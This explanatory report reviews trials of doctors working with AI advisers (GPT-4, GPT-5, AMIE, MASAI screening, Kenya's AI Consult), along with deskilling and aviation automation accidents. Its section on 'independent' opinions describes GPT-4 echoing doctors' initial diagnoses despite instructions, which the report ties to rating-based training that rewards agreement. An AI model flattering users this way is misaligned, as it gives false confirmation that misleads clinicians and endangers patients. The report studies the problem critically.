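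Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, since both the unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. The evidence does not establish this, because no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot. The doctors were also more familiar with the technology, with 39 per cent using generative AI every week, compared with 16 per cent in the earlier trial, and a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the full case. The AI-first doctors, who could skip the synthesis, did at least as well as those who got it automatically. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that every doctor now saw a complete AI answer to the whole case.

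The AI's help sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Among the 146 AI-second cases, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52.

### An independent opinion that wasn't independent

While reading the chats, the facilitator noticed that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the doctor had just written. To check, the researchers took 58 cases, half from each procedure, and counted how often GPT-4's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened 3 per cent of the time when GPT-4 had seen only the case, and 48 per cent of the time when it had also seen the doctor's answer.

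Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. But a language model generates each word from all the text in the conversation, including any text it has been told to ignore. They also point to training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user.

A second opinion is useful mainly when it differs from a mistaken first one. In the earlier worked example, the person is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, and only the AI is right on 225 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose the AI sees the person's answers and copies the mistake on 45 of those 225. Both are then wrong on 70 questions instead of 25, and the best score the team could reach by choosing between their answers falls from 97.5 to 93 per cent. The person also gets no warning of those 45 mistakes, because the AI appears to confirm them, and a doctor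 could wrongly treat that agreement as independent evidence.

This exploratory analysis measured overlap between lists of diagnoses rather than shared errors, so many of the copied diagnoses may have been reasonable. Still, developers could avoid the copying quite easily by running the AI on the case in a separate conversation and adding the doctor's answer only afterwards.

Seeing doctors' opinions can sometimes help an AI. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade-press summary of a study by Lam and colleagues (2025), reports that pooled answers from doctors helped language models rank possible diagnoses better. Several doctors together are usually more reliable than one, so the models had better information to use. In Everett's trial, showing the AI doctors' opinions was a problem because the doctors were supposed to be getting a separate opinion.

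### Right advice that doctors turned down

In a 2026 trial with a newer model, doctors often rejected advice that would have helped them. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists working in France, to diagnose up to ten complex cases. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for the group without AI and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

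In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93, which is clear evidence of under-reliance on the model. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. It is unclear from the paper how many of those 69 doctors saw a bad suggestion at all, so this isn't a reliable estimate of how easily wrong advice would mislead them.

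Two features of the trial probably made the AI look more helpful than it would be in a hospital. First, the group without AI had no other references to consult. Second, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors who worked without it, possibly because they tried less hard knowing that help was coming. The rise from 25.4 to 57.5 per cent within the AI group therefore overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better guide.

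For each trial, the table shows how far assisted doctors closed the performance gap between unaided doctors and the AI. The first row uses medians.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
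| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last two trials show augmentation, and none of the three shows synergy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), likewise found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone in studies that tested both.

Radiologists have rejected good advice from other kinds of AI too. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78 per cent of them at telling ill patients from healthy ones, yet on average they did no better when given its results, because they gave those results too little weight. They gained most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and did worse when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed letting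 the AI read the cases it is confident about, passing the rest to doctors, and showing them its opinion only when they are unsure. Under this form of deferral, doctors can neither reject good advice nor catch the AI's mistakes on the cases it reads alone.

The format of a model's advice may also affect how much doctors gain from it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that format had a large effect in an experiment on radiology cases. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

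### Wrong advice that doctors accepted

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure automation bias directly by testing what happens when the AI is wrong. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

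Doctors given the unchanged advice scored 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice. These averages include the three cases where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where it contained an error.

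The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. As Sánchez notes, measuring its effect would have required an untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with bad advice did worse than they would have done with none. Another experiment did make that comparison, with 223 health professionals. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they benefited greatly from correct AI advice, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

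Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82 to 46 among the most experienced.

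An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. A doctor who expects the AI to mark anything suspicious may look less carefully at unmarked areas.

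Some of the harm from wrong AI advice comes from how people take advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. All of these studies included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate from a working product. It is hard to say which way that biases the results, because doctors who meet frequent errors may become suspicious, while doctors who have seen hundreds of good answers may stop checking.

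Doctors kept 93 wrong answers despite good advice in one trial, and gave up right answers for bad advice in others. One possible reason is that the kidney specialists had to commit to an answer before seeing GPT-5's, while the doctors in Pakistan could look at the recommendation first. Committing first might protect a doctor against bad advice but also make good advice easier to dismiss. Everett and colleagues randomised the order and found no clear difference in overall scores, though doctors who saw the AI's answer first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But their AI was usually right, so following it usually helped. None of these trials varied both the order and the quality of the advice, and a hospital would need a trial that did before choosing a procedure.

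### Real patients' files

The cardiology trial of AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google, came closer to ordinary practice. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the files of 107 consecutive patients referred to a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Each wrote a diagnosis and a management plan, and said whether the patient needed a specialist. AMIE read only the text reports of the tests, while the cardiologists could also see the original scans and traces.

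Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which doctor had used AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of the assisted assessments and 24.3 per cent of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8 per cent of the assisted assessments and 37.4 per cent of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7 per cent of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7 per cent, and called the rest a tie. These preferences are weaker evidence than the error rates, since the specialists may have partly favoured longer answers. They praised the assisted assessments as comprehensive, but complained that some were too detailed and went beyond the evidence.

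The trial shows augmentation but can't show synergy, because it had no AI-alone arm. Adding one would have been easy, since AMIE had already filled in the same assessment form for every patient. If specialists had graded those forms too, the trial could have shown whether the cardiologists improved AMIE's assessments or made them worse.

Some evidence suggests that the cardiologists contributed. In 6.5 per cent of cases, they reported hallucinations (statements the patient's file did not support) that were probably clinically significant. AMIE once described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't mention, and corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues find it reassuring that doctors identified most of the hallucinations, but the count comes from those same doctors, so it leaves out any they failed to notice. The lower error rate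 is better evidence that such mistakes did not cancel out the benefit.

In another case, two tests gave different values for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE, which didn't have the test dates, concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologists checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. A hospital could remove this advantage of the team by giving the AI the dates.

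The graders worked at the centre where the developers had refined AMIE, but they were not the specialists who had helped refine it. Nobody used AMIE's advice to treat patients, so the trial measured the quality of written plans rather than patient outcomes.

### What written cases leave out, and what newer models change

Written cases are good for testing whether doctors can recognise correct advice. Every doctor gets the same information, and the researchers know the diagnosis. They can also plant errors, which would be unethical in a clinic.

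However, before the test begins, a clinician has already done much of the doctor's job by interviewing the patient, deciding which findings matter and writing them up clearly. This removes the doctor's chance to learn something the AI doesn't know, and it suits a language model, whose training text includes many such summaries. Both effects favour the AI working alone. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

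The scoring scheme gives doctors credit for suggesting a sensible next test but doesn't account for the test's cost, the time it takes or the risk of injuring the patient. A doctor might lose the same two points for missing a fatal condition as for missing a minor one. Six cases are also too few to include rare errors.

Researchers have begun to use less structured tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened and made suggestions while the doctor questioned a simulated patient, and also found signs of over-reliance. Barone and colleagues describe simulations in which AMIE worked without a doctor. In 100 cases with repeated visits, its management decisions were no worse than those of 21 primary care doctors, and it also did well in 105 online consultations that included images and documents.

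Those results matter for teams because written cases leave questioning patients and reading images to the doctor. An AI that can do both leaves less for a doctor to contribute. Developers have also replaced the models in these trials with stronger ones, so the AI-alone scores probably understate how well current systems perform.

Doctors' use of AI advice may improve more slowly than the models do. GPT-5 was a much stronger model than GPT-4, but doctors still rejected its correct suggestion about half the time when their own answer was wrong. Training might help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi's group, in which doctors who had taken an AI course scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. But graduates of a similar course also followed the planted errors, so hospitals that want doctors to accept more good advice still need a way to help them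 notice errors.

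## Trials and records from real patient care

In the trials on written cases, researchers could mark a doctor's answer but couldn't see how it would have affected a patient. Hospitals and clinics have also tried human-AI teams in ordinary care, where researchers can count missed cancers and failed treatments. One of the largest trials, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place in Sweden's national breast-screening programme.

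### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI. In the AI procedure, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and switched them on. They then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

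With AI, the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms. They also did 44 per cent fewer readings, the same reduction as in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

Finding more breast cancers can lead to needless treatment, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so early treatment may have helped the women who had them. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100, so some overdiagnosis is possible.

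### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that interval cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers. If the AI procedure missed dangerous cancers more often, the interval cancer rate should rise.

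The researchers tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 20 per cent, so the AI procedure would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lay below 1.20.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of 0.21 according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the procedure passed narrowly. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall in interval cancers to an 18 per cent rise. The difference could easily be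 due to chance, as an expert panel points out in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading work by almost half without a large rise in interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
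| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet the AI group ended up with 65 more. Double reading would probably have found many of these at the next round. Others may be overdiagnosed, and some may be due to chance. Later screening rounds could help separate these explanations, but the trial covered only one round, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers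 During Screening* (2026). Sánchez notes that it also did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why this team worked

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination, and an AI score determined which ones got a second reading. Only the 7.2 per cent that scored 10, where a second opinion was most likely to matter, were read twice. For most women, one reading replaced two.

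The scores also helped radiologists interpret what they saw. Very few low-scoring examinations contain a cancer, so a doubtful shadow on one of them is probably harmless, while the same shadow on an examination that scored 10 deserves a closer look. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias" and introduced it on purpose. Radiologists in the automation-bias experiments had relied on the AI in a similar way, but those researchers had planted wrong suggestions. Hiding the marks until the end gave MASAI's radiologists a chance to find a tumour that the AI had not marked.

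The radiologists also dismissed many of the AI's warnings. They were told to recall any woman in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 per cent of this group. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision. Recalling the whole group would have meant about 400 more recalls, most of them probably unnecessary. But an AI working alone could use a stricter threshold, so the figure doesn't settle whether it would need a radiologist.

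Practice may have helped too. The gain in cancers found was about 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned the results of further tests on the women they recalled. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people use AI better when they get feedback. But the 20 and 29 per cent figures are close enough that chance could explain the difference. How the AI was built into the work may also matter. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to a single radiologist's reading in other ways and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than double reading did, though they used different software.

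MASAI had no AI-alone arm, so it shows augmentation but can't test for synergy or show whether the radiologist was needed. In a press release from The Lancet that AJMC quotes, Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read each examination. That is correct, but the study also provides no evidence against replacing them, for the same reason.

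### AI that acts without a clinician

Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues tested AI alone on Swedish mammograms. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that it performed as well as two radiologists. The AI could clear women by itself, but radiologists decided whom to recall. As Hernström and colleagues describe the study, examinations above a risk threshold went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the AI's findings.

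*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates how many cancers such all-clears might miss. The researchers used 13,896 past examinations to simulate an AI clearing everything that scored 1 to 5, with no radiologist looking. This would have spared radiologists 54 per cent of the examinations and prevented 39 per cent of the false alarms. It would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.6 per cent. The cleared examinations included 24 per cent of the later interval cancers, but the radiologists had missed those too. An earlier Swedish simulation, described in Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, also found that AI scores could spare radiologists more than half of their mammograms.

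If the AI had missed the same 1.6 per cent in MASAI's control group, it would have missed about four of the 262 cancers. MASAI's AI procedure found 76 more cancers than the control group. A programme might accept those misses if the time saved let radiologists find more cancers elsewhere. But the Norwegian sample was unusual because about 9 per cent of its examinations came from women with cancer, whereas screening found cancer in about half a per cent of MASAI's control group. A simulation also can't show how well radiologists would read the remaining examinations if they no longer read any easy ones.

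The best evidence for medical AI that acts without a clinician comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Sánchez describes the main trial, in which an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes and no specialist checked its readings at the clinic. The system detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Both results met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorised the system in 2018.

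Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates, the system would refer 87 of them to an eye specialist and wrongly clear the other 13. It would also refer 84 healthy people, but the specialist can quickly correct those false alarms, since the system decides only who needs a fuller examination. Nobody would catch the 13 missed cases until the next screening. How much those misses matter depends on the care patients would get without the system. A clinic with an eye specialist on site might do better to use the specialist, while a clinic whose patients would otherwise get no eye examination gains 87 early diagnoses. The trial measured the system's accuracy but not whether patients kept their sight.

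This remained the exception in 2026. In all the other image-reading and detection trials in Sánchez's review that year, a clinician was responsible for the final decision. Sánchez chose studies selectively, so the review is not a complete list of autonomous systems. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening, but describes it as support for radiologists.

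Clinicians may not notice when a system works badly, even if they are left in charge. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge how often the alerts are right overall.

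Another system that Sánchez describes was given the wrong goal, the problem that worries alignment theorists. It chose patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system chose too few Black patients. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The system predicted costs well, and its users could not have found the flaw by checking one prediction at a time. Hospitals need to audit results across many patients whether or not a person approves each decision.

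### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice treat most patients without a doctor. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The advice was reasonably good, since an audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice.

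Penda therefore changed how the advice reached clinicians. The second version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes part of the record. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read and acknowledge a serious warning before continuing.

Penda needed many attempts to get the details right. It first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also gave red warnings for minor gaps in a patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold to stop clinicians from ignoring warnings altogether. It judged quick answers more useful than the better answers of slower models. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that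 clinicians at first disregarded more than 35 per cent of critical warnings, and that managers had to coach them and track the warnings they ignored.

Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians and studied 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. But Sofi reports two deaths that clinicians might have prevented if they had followed the warnings.

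Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent test was important. The physicians also judged care from the same notes the AI had checked. A tool that reminds clinicians to write things down will reduce the errors in their notes even if they treat patients as before.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of the AI group's patients and 2.0 per cent of the others.

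The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower. The confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in failures, which could mislead readers who don't know the raw result. The adjustment was reasonable because the groups' patients came from different clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI patients also had sicker patients, the raw figures would hide a benefit. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and might be due to chance, is weak evidence. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about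 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

The notes did improve, with experts more likely to rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use or how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. This makes it more likely that some of the improvement was in the notes and not in the care.

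Clinicians also continued to disregard good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4 per cent. Some clinicians may have known things that weren't in the notes, but this looks mostly like under-reliance, so the trial tested advice that people often didn't take.

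Neither study had an AI-alone arm, and adding one would be hard because the AI has only the notes that a clinician writes. Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult warned her about a high heart rate that she had overlooked, so she listened with a stethoscope and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The case shows how partners with different evidence can correct each other, though we can't infer much from one remembered success about how often this happens.

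### Deskilling

The main evidence that working with AI can weaken a doctor's own skill comes from colonoscopy. During the procedure, AI software highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of patients in whom they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised this share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in the first and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the second. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small. A doctor who gets used to the highlighting may search less carefully without it, much as pilots can lose practice at flying by hand.

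Budzyń and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, which Sánchez describes. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

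Nobody randomised the doctors or the patients, so something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, the patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the second period might have been healthier, or the season might have affected who came in. Sánchez adds that three months in one country can't show whether the loss lasts. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from lower effort. Doctors who could still find adenomas as well as before might have concentrated less when the software was off. A hospital could correct low effort more easily than lost skill, but patients would be equally worse off in the meantime.

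Even if the whole fall was real, AI could still be worth using. If it raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a hospital would have a higher overall rate as long as it used AI in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of its colonoscopies. This rough calculation combines results from different hospitals and counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one. It also leaves out the doctor's role in finding what the software fails to highlight. If doctors become worse at this, the team loses some of the benefit of having a person there.

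The Kenyan clinics may have seen the opposite effect. During the 2025 study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first warning was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, and Korom and colleagues believe that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes. The fall may partly reflect clinicians learning to write notes that did not trigger red warnings. AI Consult responds after the clinician has written something down, so clinicians practise making the judgment before they get feedback, whereas colonoscopy software highlights a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can wait for the highlight. No study has compared how the two designs affect skill.

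Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Sánchez suggests that hospitals consider regularly checking how well their doctors work without AI. These checks would give doctors some practice, but patients examined without the software might lose its benefits.

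## Accidents and safety records from aircraft and cars

Industrial plants and airlines faced the problem of lost practice decades before hospitals did. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder, because people still have to handle the rare, difficult moments but lose the practice and attention they need to do so.

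### The job that automation leaves behind

Engineers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they understand well enough, so the operator still has to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

An operator who takes over needs manual skill, which fades without use. She also needs to know how the process behaves, which people learn mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, and what it is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

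Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings is a poor remedy, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant installed it because it decides faster and better than a person.

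Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever intervene. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where shutting down is cheap and safe, the machine should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have this option.

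The argument explains why people handle emergencies badly, but it doesn't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. A machine that prevents 100 ordinary accidents may be worth having even if its operator is worse at preventing the 101st. Bainbridge also describes research in which pilots reported planning further ahead in an emergency when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think.

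### How well people watch and how fast they take over

Complacency is a problem as well as boredom. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied, so people seem to stop checking a machine that performs consistently.

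Drivers also vary widely in how quickly they take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching and 6.1 for those who had been reading. A car at that speed travels roughly 145 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. People would probably react faster in an emergency, but a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not yet know what to do.

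### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble started, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

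*Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, reconstructs what followed. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he couldn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

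The copilots knew at once that they had lost their speed readings, but they didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled, even though the false readings lasted only about a minute. They had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data. It came back when a copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

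BEA listed both the faulty readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. Flying's *The Final Chapter* says that almost all of the events BEA identified were matters of crew training and expectations. The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the automation flew the easy part and handed over the hard part without notice to people who had never practised it. The crew had four minutes, much longer than a driver usually gets but far less than the quarter of an hour plant operators took to get a feel for a process that was working normally.

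### A flight that its crew saved

Seven months earlier, the crew of another A330 had coped with a worse failure of automation. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers should have filtered these out, but they reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed its nose down sharply, twice in less than three minutes. The captain pulled back on his control stick and regained control each time. He then flew by hand to Learmonth in Western Australia, the nearest suitable airport.

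The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, but nobody died. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated and judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. Engineers had not foreseen this pattern of false data, so they had no automatic remedy for it. Licklider wanted a person on hand for improbable events like this.

We can't tell from these two flights whether crews usually succeed or fail. In one, the pilots had to interpret missing information, while in the other, the machine did something plainly wrong and the pilots could feel it.

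### Flying with fewer pilots

Both crews had at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether large airliners could operate with one. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), by Dutch and German aerospace researchers, assesses the risks.

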